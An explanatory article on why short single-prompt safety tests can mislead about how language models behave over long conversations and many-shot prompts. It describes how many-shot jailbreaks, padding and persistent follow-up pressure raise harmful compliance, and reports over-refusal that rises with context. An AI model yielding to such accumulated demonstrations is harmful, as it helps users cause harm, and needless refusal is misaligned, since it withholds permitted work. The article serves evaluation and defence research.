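# Short-prompt safety evaluations and misbehaviour in long contexts

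## Dispositional evaluations and what makes a context long

A dispositional evaluation tests how a language model tends to behave in a given kind of situation, such as whether it refuses a dangerous request, flatters the user, or invents a source. A capability evaluation measures what the model is able to do. Developers consult both before they release a model. Many dispositional evaluations consist of short prompts, each given to the model once and followed by a single response. But after release, people talk to the model for hours, give it book-length documents, or leave it to work through a software project in hundreds of steps. How much can developers conclude from short tests about the model's behaviour in such long use?

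Researchers who apply psychometrics to AI call dispositions "propensities". In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released rubrics and test items for 28 of them, including risk aversion and conformity. Their method comes from *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which attributes some failures to tendencies that distort a model's decisions rather than to a lack of ability. It also criticises most existing indicators of propensity for merely aggregating a bias without a formal model. An aggregate depends on the prompts used, so a different set can give a different number.

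### How a single-prompt test works

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the report published alongside the model, describes a single-turn test as assessing one response to one user query. Evaluators write a set of prompts, and the model answers each in a fresh conversation. A judge, often a second language model with a written rubric, labels every response. The rate is the share of responses with a given label. If *x* is a prompt from the set and *B* is the event that the judge finds misbehaviour, the test estimates the average of Pr(*B* | *x*) over the set.

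Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports a test using prompts that ask for harmful help in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The harmless response rate, the share of prompts to which the response did not facilitate the harm, was 94.67% without a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before anything the user writes). With the near-final system prompt of Anthropic's consumer site, it was 99.53%. The failure rate therefore fell about elevenfold, from 5.33% to 0.47%, with no change to the model's weights. The system prompt also raised refusals of benign requests from 0% to 0.34%.

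The judge also affects the harmless rate. Anthropic grades this test conservatively, and many of the flagged responses discouraged the harmful act while still giving some procedural detail. A more lenient rubric would have produced a higher rate from the same responses. So even the simplest dispositional figure depends on the prompt set, system prompt and judge as well as the model.

### What the model reads before it responds

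Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. The context is everything the model reads before its next response, and the context window is the largest number of tokens it accepts. Windows have grown from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 2 million in Grok 4 Fast, according to *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025). A 100-token test prompt fills 0.005% of the larger window.

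A persona prompt is an instruction to speak or act as a described character. Romero and colleagues give the example of a middle-aged grocery executive who likes bowling, and they distinguish a persona from personality, the more general traits that influence how the persona is expressed. A shot is one worked example of a behaviour placed in the prompt, such as a question with its answer filled in. A turn is one user message and the model's response to it. Some studies count each message separately, which roughly doubles the apparent length. For example, the longest conversations in Salmani and Lewis (2026), *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, reach "depth 101" and contain 51 responses by the model under test. When an experiment varies the amount of context, that amount is the dose, and it needs a unit (tokens, turns or shots) and a description of what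 the added context contains.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, write the context at turn *t* as

*h*ₜ = (*u*₁, *a*₁, …, *u*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *u*ₜ),

where the *u*'s are user messages and the *a*'s are the model's responses. A single-turn test covers only *h*₁, which is the first user message alone (plus a system prompt, if there is one). From the second turn onwards the context contains the model's own earlier words. Two models that receive identical user messages therefore stop reading identical contexts after one response, and a model that has given way once reads its own concession every time it answers again.

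### Four things that grow together

As a conversation goes on, four things may increase: the amount of text, the number of exchanges, the number of examples of some behaviour in the context, and the pressure from a user who adapts to each response. They tend to rise together in ordinary use, but an experimenter can vary them separately. Pasting in a novel and asking one question about it adds a lot of text in a single exchange. Fifty one-line exchanges add very little text. A single message can contain a hundred worked examples. A user who adapts may need only three or four turns to apply pressure, because the pressure comes from choosing each message in light of the last response.

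When a context is long because it contains more text, the effect can differ between models. Hadeliya and colleagues gave harmful tasks to agents, which are models that act through tools such as search or e-mail, and padded the tasks with random tokens. As the padding grew, GPT-4.1-nano refused more often and Grok 4 Fast refused less often. The effect can also differ between behaviours. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) put questions with false premises into contexts of increasing length. Sycophancy and fabrication stayed flat, but outright refusals to answer rose, in Claude Haiku from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 89.6% at 128,000. A test that tracked only sycophancy would have missed this rise in refusals.

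The number of exchanges is harder to isolate because every exchange also adds content. *TurnWise* (2026) compares a model's answer at the end of a conversation with the same model's answer to an equivalent single prompt. If the conversational answer loses more than half of these comparisons, the conversational format has made the answers worse. The study measures answer quality, which is a capability, but the same pairing would also work for dispositions.

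*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) tests more directly what earlier exchanges contribute. Agents completed up to 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking a bank balance, before a harmful request arrived. Qwen3-30B acted safely on 59% of harmful requests at the start of a session and on 79% after 20 tasks. When both sides of the earlier exchanges were emptied, leaving only the turn structure, Qwen's safe-action rate instead fell from 60% to 50%. Llama-3.3-70B, however, gained 33 percentage points from the empty exchanges alone. The effect of 20 turns therefore depends on their content and on the model, so a turn count alone is a poor measure of what a long context contributes.

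Longer safety tests usually also put more pressure on the model, because most of them have a simulated user who keeps trying. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, another Claude model plays the user, following a written specification of persona, objectives and tactics. If the tested model gives in on the eighth turn, the cause may be the number of turns or how cunning the eighth message was. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, point out this confound and remove part of it. They wrote 500 three-turn conversations in which a user describes a serious illness, declares an intention to self-treat and asks for guidance on medication. The two follow-up messages stay the same whatever the model replies. Across eight models, 26.4% of responses were unsafe at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third.

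Nobody adapted to anything in those conversations, yet the wording of the follow-ups still pushed. Among conversations that began safely, the share of unsafe responses at turn two was 79.9% when the user asked what other people in the same position do, and 21.5% when the user asked about obtaining the medicine from a pharmacy. The turn number is identical in both cases. (The types of follow-up were not randomised across scenarios, so the fourfold difference is descriptive.)

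This is why a finding about one component does not carry over to another. Padding contains no earlier concession by the model and no user who wants something, so a model that behaves consistently through 200,000 tokens of filler may still give in during a short argument. A steep decline under a determined adversary is also weak evidence of how a model will behave in a long session of routine coding. Comparing a benchmark's single-turn and multi-turn scores does not separate the components either. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, scores were 0.685 on multi-turn tasks and 0.742 on single-turn tasks. The paper lists three possible reasons for the gap: the longer tasks may be harder, their rubrics may require more, and the judge scores a reply that follows the model's own earlier replies.

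Anthropic's single-turn and multi-turn scores are also hard to compare because they use different units. The single-turn scores are shares of responses, while the multi-turn scores are shares of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, with each conversation graded against a rubric specific to the risk area. A model could score 95% on single-turn tests and 90% on multi-turn tests without having deteriorated at all.

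### Three ways a short test can mislead

The most obvious danger is that the rate of misbehaviour per response rises with context. All eight models in the medication study gave more unsafe responses at the second turn than at the first, so first-turn figures badly underestimated the risk at the next turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 25.8% to 91.2%. Salmani and Lewis found declines in safety that continued through much longer adversarial conversations.

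A short test can also mislead when the rate does not move at all. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of responses, at every turn alike, and each turn is independent of the others. It gets through one turn without a failure with probability 0.99, and through 50 turns with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%.

If a model has an independent 1% chance of failing on each response, it is more likely than not to fail at least once in 69 turns. The model's disposition hasn't changed, and the short test measured the failure rate per response correctly. The mistake is to read that rate as a rate per conversation. The risk grows because there are more responses, not because the context is longer, so 69 separate one-turn conversations would carry the same risk.

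The calculation does not require strict independence between turns. The hazard *h*(*t*) is the probability of a failure at turn *t*, given none before. The probability of getting through *T* turns without a failure is the product of 1 − *h*(*t*) over those turns. If the hazard never falls below *p*, that product is at most (1 − *p*)ᵀ, so the probability of at least one failure is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ. Li and colleagues prove this as part of their argument that training on single responses cannot by itself bound the risk of a whole dialogue. The same product underlies survival curves, which plot the share of conversations still free of failure at each turn.

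The argument does need the hazard to stay up among conversations that have not yet failed, and a short test does not establish that. With an average failure rate of 1% per turn, the share of 50-turn conversations containing a failure could be anywhere from 1%, if the same 1% of conversations fail at every turn, to 50%, if no conversation fails twice. Real failures do cluster within conversations. If the three turns in the study by Jamil and Schmitt had been independent, their pooled rates would imply an unsafe response in about 87% of conversations, but the observed share was 71.6%. Pooling strong and weak models could explain part of that gap, but a gap also appears within a single model. GPT-5.4 would have reached 88% under independence but reached 74.2%. The 39.5% figure is therefore best treated as a worked example rather than a forecast.

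Claude Fable 5.1's 0.47% failure rate on the consumer site applies to harmful requests. Most turns in most conversations contain none, so the rate doesn't directly apply to someone drafting letters. If failures were independent, someone who sent fifty harmful requests would get at least one harmful answer about 21% of the time.

Short tests are often used to compare models, but the ranking may change in longer conversations. In the medication study, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked sixth of eight on first responses, ahead of GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick, but last over whole conversations, with an unsafe response in 97.2% of them. The four safest models kept the same order on both measures. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.732 between its single-turn and multi-turn rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. GLM-4-32B moved from sixth to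 first and DeepSeek-V2-Lite from third to eighth. That benchmark organises its single-turn items by risk domain and its conversations by mechanism, so some of the change in ranking may reflect content rather than length.

Short tests can also make an agent look less safe than it is later in a session. All seven agents that Sun and colleagues examined were safer after 20 ordinary tasks than at the start of a session, by 9 to 52 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B went from 5.7% safe to 57.8%. Most agent benchmarks present the harmful request first, with nothing before it, which is when these agents were least safe. Safety can also stay the same over a conversation. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), safety scores stayed stable when users made clear over several turns that their intentions were benign.

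Some apparent gains may not be real improvements in safety. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers many of the extra refusals they recorded under heavy padding. GPT-4.1-nano's completion rate on benign tasks also fell from 80% to 40% at 200,000 tokens, and a model that has lost track of its task can seem cautious if the judge only counts refusals.

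## Experiments that vary the number of demonstrations in the prompt

Examples of a behaviour are the easiest part of a long context to control, because an experimenter can keep the final question fixed and change only the number of examples before it. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) did this with up to 256 examples, or "shots". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse, and the jailbreak in this study consisted only of examples. The study produced a dose-response curve for misbehaviour, which plots how often a model misbehaves against the amount of context it has read.

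### The many-shot study

Each prompt contained an invented dialogue in which an assistant repeatedly behaved badly, followed by a new question for the model being tested. The model received all of this as a single message, so its own responses did not affect the number of demonstrations, as they would in a real conversation.

Anil and colleagues tested three kinds of misbehaviour. The first was compliance with harmful requests, in four categories with 512 questions each. The second was expressing psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism or two related tendencies on yes/no personality questionnaires. The third was insulting a user who had asked something harmless. They ran most experiments on Claude 2.0 and also gave the psychopathy questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B.

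According to the paper's summary, the attack "doesn't work at all with 5 shots" on Claude 2.0 but works consistently with 256. The rates for harmful requests show what happened in between:

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
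| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

With 512 questions, 0.4% is two responses. Someone who tested Claude 2.0 at one shot and again at four would have seen no trend. But the model still declined most violent or hateful requests after 205 shots, so "consistently" is an overstatement. The summary also fits the insult results poorly. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about eight shots, so five shots almost certainly had some effect.

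The transition point is the number of demonstrations, or shots, at which a behaviour becomes more likely than not. Claude 2.0 had no single safe number of shots, because its transition point differed by behaviour. It was about eight shots for insults, between 64 and 128 for discrimination, and more than 205 for violent or hateful content.

On the psychopathy questionnaire, all five models gave the psychopathic answer close to 100% of the time with more than 128 shots. A questionnaire score from a short prompt therefore describes a model only at that number of shots. The result doesn't show that the examples make a model psychopathic in everything it does, because a yes/no answer is an easy pattern to continue and the questionnaire doesn't test whether the model would act differently on a real task.

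The variety of the examples mattered as well as their number. Examples drawn only from the discrimination category failed to make Claude 2.0 comply with requests for deception. Examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception.

Part of the team repeated the experiment with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of the requests after 128 shots. The most successful attack that HarmBench's developers had reported against the same model succeeded on 2%.

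### Negative log-probability and the power law

Counting bad responses is a crude way to study rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 responses, a test with 512 questions will usually record no misbehaviour, even if the rate rises tenfold. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful response, whether or not the model produced it.

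A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The negative log-probability is the logarithm of this product with the sign reversed, so a lower value means a more likely response. For a one-word answer, using natural logarithms, 0.69 corresponds to a probability of 50%, 4.6 to 1%, and 13.8 to one in a million. For a response several sentences long, the value can reach the hundreds because the exact wording is one of very many possible wordings. For such responses, changes in the value are more informative than the value itself.

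Averaged over questions, the negative log-probability followed a power law in the number of shots *n*:

−E[log P(harmful response | *n* shots)] = *C* · *n*⁻ᵅ + *K*

*K* is the level that the curve approaches as the number of shots grows without limit. If *K* is zero, the logarithm of the negative log-probability is log *C* − α log *n*, a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The intercept, log *C*, is the line's height at one shot and reflects how unlikely the behaviour is to begin with. The exponent α is the line's steepness and reflects how quickly further examples make the behaviour more likely. With α = 0.5, quadrupling the number of shots halves the negative log-probability.

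Suppose that two models answer a yes/no questionnaire, that *C* is 5 and *K* is 0 for both, and that each model's probability of giving the bad answer is the same for every question. After one shot, that probability is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, for both models. If α is 0.5 for one model and 0.1 for the other, then after 256 shots the first gives the bad answer 73% of the time and the second 6%. A one-shot test cannot distinguish these models, because *n*⁻ᵅ equals 1 at one shot for any α.

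A test at four or five shots does contain some information about α, but often not much. The simple power law also breaks down at zero shots, where *n*⁻ᵅ is infinite. Anil and colleagues found that a modified version described some of their data better:

*C* · (1 + *n*/*n*₀)⁻ᵅ + *K*

Here *n*₀ is another constant fitted to the data. The curve is nearly flat while *n* is much smaller than *n*₀. If *n*₀ is 32 and α is 0.5, four shots reduce the first term by about 6%, while 256 shots reduce it by two thirds. So a short test mostly measures the starting level and provides little information about the effect of a long prompt.

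The same kind of law described six question-answering tasks that had nothing to do with safety, such as trivia and logic problems. Models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. If harmful examples work through the same mechanism as helpful ones, developers may find it hard to remove the first effect and keep the second. (The similar curves are only indirect evidence for a shared mechanism. The next section takes up one explanation, in which examples act as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing.)

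Larger models were often more susceptible. In the Claude 2.0 family, they had larger exponents and needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of misbehaviour. This may not be a general rule. In an older family of models, Anil and colleagues could fit results on two ordinary benchmarks with one exponent for all sizes, so size changed only the level of the curve. This simpler formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questionnaire.

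### Fine-tuning and changes to the prompt

Anil and colleagues measured how the power law changed under two standard forms of fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. In supervised learning, the model imitates good responses, and in reinforcement learning, it receives rewards for them. Both raised the intercept, which made misbehaviour less likely when the prompt contained few demonstrations, but neither reduced the exponent.

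The researchers then trained models specifically against the attack, using prompts with up to ten harmful examples followed by a harmless response. When they tested prompts with up to 30 examples, the intercept had again risen and the exponent had hardly changed. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, says this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

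The formula shows how large an improvement on a short test can go with a modest delay. If *K* is zero, the transition point for a one-word answer is

*n** = (*C* / 0.69)^(1/α).

The model with *C* = 5 and α = 0.5 has a transition point of 52 shots. If fine-tuning doubles *C* to 10 and leaves α unchanged, the probability of misbehaviour after one shot falls from 0.7% to 0.005%, almost a 150-fold improvement, and the transition point moves to 208 shots. A developer who ran only the short test would see the 150-fold improvement and might reasonably think the problem was solved.

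Anil and colleagues accept that raising the intercept could be enough for a model with a limited context window, such as one that holds fewer than 208 examples. But they worry that an attacker can combine many-shot prompting with other jailbreaks, which lower the intercept again and so bring the transition point back within the context window.

In one experiment, changing the prompt worked much better than fine-tuning. The researchers placed a warning before and after the incoming text, reminding the model that the question might be a trick and that it was free to refuse. With 205 shots, the warning reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, and the rate stayed low at every shorter length tested, down to eight shots. Placing 20 examples of refusals before the prompt reduced the 205-shot rate only to 54%. These figures come from one model, and the researchers left the warning's effect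 on ordinary usefulness for later work. Within the tested range, though, the warning removed most of the effect of adding shots. A dose-response curve, like a single-prompt rate, therefore depends on the text that the developer adds as well as on the model.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) challenges the finding that fine-tuning does not change the exponent. Ackerman and Panickssery reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations. Some of these contained many-shot attacks with an appropriate final response, and others were ordinary conversations. The slope became much flatter and disappeared on some test sets. The table gives the share of inappropriate responses before and after fine-tuning, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 100 questions per set. The longest prompts had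 48 shots, except in the third set of harmful requests, where they had 28.

| Test set | 0 shots, before / after | 4 shots, before / after | Longest prompt, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 5% / 2% | 4% / 2% | 44% / 2% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 1% / 0% | 6% / 0% | 29% / 1% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 1% / 0% | 3% / 7% | 21% / 4% |
| Insults | 2% / 2% | 42% / 2% | 96% / 0% |

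Before fine-tuning, the four zero-shot rates were within four percentage points of one another, but the rates at the longest prompts ranged from 21% to 96%. The zero-shot test also showed almost none of the benefit of the training. The zero-shot rate for insults was 2% both before and after training, while the 48-shot rate fell from 96% to zero. A short test can therefore fail to show whether a fix worked.

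Fine-tuning flattened the curve here but not in the earlier study, a difference Ackerman and Panickssery credit to their training data. Half of their attack examples replaced the model's standard speaker labels with others, and they report that without such examples the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. The range of shot counts may be just as important. Their training prompts contained up to 49 harmful requests or 65 insults and their tests stopped at 48 shots, so they measured resistance at shot counts covered in training. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten shots and tested on up to 30, so they measured whether resistance extended to larger counts.

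Even after the training, the model remained somewhat sensitive to the number of demonstrations on the first set of harmful requests. Ackerman and Panickssery project that it would begin to comply with these requests at around 256 demonstrations, or about 32,000 tokens, which is four times its context window. They also acknowledge that the flat slopes might turn downwards in prompts longer than they could test. Their result refutes the idea that fine-tuning can never alter the slope, but it leaves open whether training on one range of demonstration counts protects a model at much higher counts.

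### Models from 2025 and 2026

Claude 2.0 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and developers have known about many-shot jailbreaking since before its publication. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that plain harmful question-and-answer examples had a 0% success rate on GPT-5.4. This is a change from the models of 2023, but the paper studies prompts with few examples, and the success rate on Claude 2.0 was also at or near zero with four examples.

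*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, with multimodal attacks. In all seven, the success rate rose with the number of harmful examples. It also rose when harmful examples made up a larger share of the total and when the examples were more harmful. GPT-5.4 can therefore look immune to many-shot prompts in one format even though adding examples makes attacks more successful in another, so a claim that a model resists such prompts needs to name the format.

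Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, studied two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They gave each model the same harmful question after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples and recorded its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it reads. On a two-dimensional map of these activations, the question started among harmful requests, moved towards harmless ones at each step, and ended among them at 16 examples. This result is only suggestive, because a two-dimensional map discards most of what happens in a network. But it fits the log-probability results, in which each example shifts the model a little even when the response stays the same.

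Chen and colleagues also tested a defence that adds one fixed example of a refusal after the user's question. They report that it substantially reduced the success of several attacks on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two open models. Anil and colleagues had found that 20 refusals at the start of the prompt barely helped. Position may explain the difference, since an example placed after the question comes immediately before the model's response, but the two studies also used different models and examples.

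Outsiders often cannot measure the power law on commercial models, because doing so requires token probabilities that some developers do not provide. Anil and colleagues left out Google DeepMind's models for this reason. Outsiders can instead count bad responses, but with few demonstrations the count is often zero whatever the power law's slope.

### Narrow examples and broad misbehaviour

In most of these experiments, the examples show the same kind of misbehaviour that the test measures. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead studied emergent misalignment, in which bad examples from one narrow area lead to bad behaviour in unrelated areas. Each prompt contained eight examples of an assistant giving reckless advice about money or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 test questions. More than half of these questions were about unrelated topics, such as wishes,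 philosophy and creative writing.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers to 30.6% of the questions after the financial examples and to 32.3% after the sports examples. The rates were 0.6% and 0.8% when the prompt presented the same harmful sentences as documents to consult rather than as behaviour to continue.

A further experiment by Liu and colleagues complicates extrapolation from these results to ordinary conversations. They placed eight bad answers in the model's own conversation history and then asked an unrelated question. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers at most 4.8% of the time. When the bad answers were financial advice and the user also asked the model to continue in the same manner, the rate rose to 52.4% for Gemini and 35.2% for Grok. In four tests on Gemini that included such a request, adding a system message that labelled the harmful block as untrusted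 evidence reduced misaligned answers from between 40% and 56% to none in 105 responses.

Adding demonstrations had a different effect here than in the many-shot study. In Gemini, the financial examples had the strongest effect at two to eight shots and a weaker effect in longer prompts, because the model refused more often. A power law cannot describe this rise and fall. A tester who ran only the longest prompt, assuming it must be the hardest, would have underestimated the problem. Several open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect of demonstrations even at 128 shots, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

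GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in a smaller screening test. Each condition had only 32 responses, and zero failures in 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Grok 4.1's rate in the full test with financial examples was 10.9%, not far above that limit. An effect as large as Gemini's is therefore very unlikely in these three models, but a small one is still possible.

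The choice of judge also affected the rates. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the responses, and a human rater checked 80 of them from the follow-up experiments, a sample that deliberately included difficult cases. The rater confirmed all 14 failures the judge had found and identified 20 more. Each of those 20 came from a condition that encouraged misbehaviour. If a judge misses failures mainly where they are most common, the measured dose-response curve will be flatter than the true one.

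## A mathematical model of how context shifts behaviour

The power law describes how quickly misbehaviour becomes more likely as examples accumulate, but not why. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that this happens because each example is evidence about which character's answers the language model is continuing. A hundred callous answers are much stronger evidence of a callous character than one. Their formula has three parts: a prior, which is how likely the character is before any examples; the evidence each example adds; and a discount that makes later examples count for less.

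### From the prior to the transition point

The formula uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, −2 to about 12%, and −6 to about 0.25%. The sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts log-odds back into a probability.

Let *c* be the hypothesis that the answers come from a particular persona, such as a psychopath, and *c*′ the hypothesis that they don't. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of *c* after the model has read a context *x*:

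log [P(*c* | *x*) / P(*c*′ | *x*)] = log [P(*c*) / P(*c*′)] + log [P(*x* | *c*) / P(*x* | *c*′)]

The first term on the right is the prior, *b*, which is well below zero for a persona that safety training has suppressed. The second term compares how well the two hypotheses predict the examples.

Bigelow and colleagues assume that a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for each example answer it predicts incorrectly. If all *N* examples fit the persona, *c* predicts every answer correctly and *c*′ predicts none, so the evidence for *c* over *c*′ grows in proportion to *N*. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would give the hundredth example as much weight as the first.

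Language models appear to give it less, and here the researchers borrow from the power law. They assume that the negative log-probability of the *n*th example exceeds its long-run level by *A*/*n*ᵅ, with α between 0 and 1. Over *N* examples, the excess adds up to approximately *A* · *N*¹⁻ᵅ / (1 − α). They use this total in place of *N* and write γ for *A* / (1 − α), which gives

log-odds = *b* + γ*N*¹⁻ᵅ

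P(behaviour | *N* shots) = σ(*b* + γ*N*¹⁻ᵅ)

Here γ is the strength of the evidence and α is the discount. The signs follow the paper's equations 3 and 9. Its equation 5 has a minus sign before both terms, which would make the behaviour rarer with every example. The second line also assumes that the model gives the persona's answer at a rate equal to the probability it assigns to the persona, so the rate can rise to 100%.

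At the transition point the log-odds are zero. Setting *b* + γ*N*¹⁻ᵅ = 0 and solving for *N* gives

*N** = (−*b* / γ)^(1/(1−α)).

Because the exponent is greater than 1, the number of examples needed to reach the transition point grows more than proportionally with the initial resistance −*b*. With α = 0.5, doubling −*b* quadruples the number of examples needed.

### An invented example

With the made-up values *b* = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are −6 + √*N*.

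| Shots | Log-odds | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.25% |
| 1 | −5 | 0.67% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% |

The log-odds rise by two units between 0 and 4 shots and by another two between 16 and 36. The first rise adds about 1.6 percentage points to the probability and the second adds 38. So the behaviour seems to appear suddenly, even though the evidence has been building up, at a slowing rate, since the first example.

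A tester who asks 100 questions with no examples has a 78% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. With four examples, the tester should expect 1.8 bad responses on average, and still has a 16% chance of seeing none. Neither result would give the tester reason to expect the same model to misbehave 88% of the time with 64 examples.

Even if the tester knew the exact probabilities at 0 and 4 shots, 0.25% and 1.8%, they could not determine the transition point. Those two values fix *b* at −6 and the evidence from four examples at 2, but they leave the discount α unknown. The transition point is 4 · 3^(1/(1−α)), which is 12 shots if α is 0, 36 if α is 0.5, and 972 if α is 0.8. A third measurement at one shot could in principle determine α, because these three cases predict rates of 0.4%, 0.7% and 1.1%. However, telling those rates apart by counting bad responses would take well over a thousand questions.

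The example also shows that the formula is not equivalent to the power law. Under a power law that falls towards zero, each quadrupling of the shots divides the negative log-probability by the same factor. Here it falls from 4.0 to 2.1 between 4 and 16 shots, a factor of about two, and then to 0.13 at 64 shots, a factor of about 17. The two formulas can give similar predictions at low doses but different ones beyond the transition.

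### The test on persona questionnaires

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions, similar to those in the many-shot study. The sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the view that life has no meaning. The persona's answer is "yes" to half the questions in each set and "no" to the rest, so a model can't match the persona by always agreeing. The prompts contained between 0 and 128 answered questions, laid out as earlier exchanges in a chat. The researchers read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, three small open models from 2024.

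They also varied a second influence, activation steering, in which an experimenter adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activations as it runs. The vector is the average difference between the activations for answers that fit the persona and for answers that don't. In the formula, steering adds a constant to the log-odds:

log-odds = *am* + *b* + γ*N*¹⁻ᵅ,

where *m* is the strength of the steering and *a* is its effect per unit. Steering therefore acts like a change in the prior and slides the whole curve sideways. In the invented example, a push of +2 would move the transition point from 36 shots to 16, and a push of −2 would move it to 64. The relation held only for moderate steering. With very strong steering, the answers drifted towards chance, even in long prompts.

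For each model and questionnaire, the researchers fitted the four constants to 725 average probabilities, one for each combination of 25 shot counts and 29 steering strengths. On held-out data, predicted and measured probabilities correlated at about 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. For transition points, the correlation was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

The correlations are impressive for a formula with four constants, but the held-out data were steering strengths, not shot counts. In each round the researchers set aside up to three neighbouring strengths and predicted their curves from those at the remaining strengths, which covered the full range of 0 to 128 shots. Most of the strengths were only 0.1 apart. The test therefore shows that the formula interpolates well between curves whose long-prompt ends are already known. A safety tester would want to predict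 a model's behaviour at a hundred shots from measurements at a few, and the test doesn't show that the formula can do this. High correlations are also weak evidence of accuracy on rare misbehaviour, since confusing a rate of 0.1% with one of 1% barely affects a correlation across probabilities from 0 to 100%.

Each data point is an average over 100 random prompts, and Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that the formula fits averages better than raw data. Averaging can hide differences between prompts. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that half of the prompts have *b* = −3 and half have *b* = −9, with γ and α as before. The first half reach their transition at 9 shots and the second half at 81. The average still crosses 50% at 36 shots, although no individual prompt does so there. At four shots, the average rate is 13.5%, compared with 1.8% when every prompt has *b* = −6. Developers therefore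 can't use the transition point of an average curve to determine when the most vulnerable prompts begin to fail.

In further checks on other tasks and models, the correlation was 0.96 when the examples taught Llama-3.1-8B to swap the three labels in a sentiment-classification task. Learning the swap took many more shots than the personas did. The correlation fell to 0.87 for traits that the model readily expresses anyway, such as an interest in science. It was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, but that model began to match the personas after only a few examples. Larger models may generally shift sooner, though one model isn't enough to establish this. If they do, a test with four or five shots would catch more in them than in the small models.

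### Is it really Bayesian updating?

Other curves fit this kind of data about as well. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a different Bayesian formula and compares it with the two versions of the power law and a logistic curve. The comparison used seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on tasks that included personality questionnaires and harmful requests. All four curves had average normalised errors between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The paper concludes that the results are compatible with Bayesian updating but don't prove it.

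Arora and colleagues ran the test a safety tester would want, although only on toy networks trained on artificial data. They fitted each formula to the first 5% of the points on each curve and predicted the remaining 95%. The Bayesian formula had the lowest error, at 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the simple power law and 0.114 for the modified one. The modified power law had fitted the complete curves slightly better than the Bayesian formula, so a good fit to a whole curve does not reliably show which formula will extrapolate well.

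When they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, they found that tuning had lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour but had not prevented many-shot jailbreaks. This corresponds to a lower *b* with the evidence term unchanged. The result need not hold for all training, since Ackerman and Panickssery flattened the slope by training on many-shot attacks.

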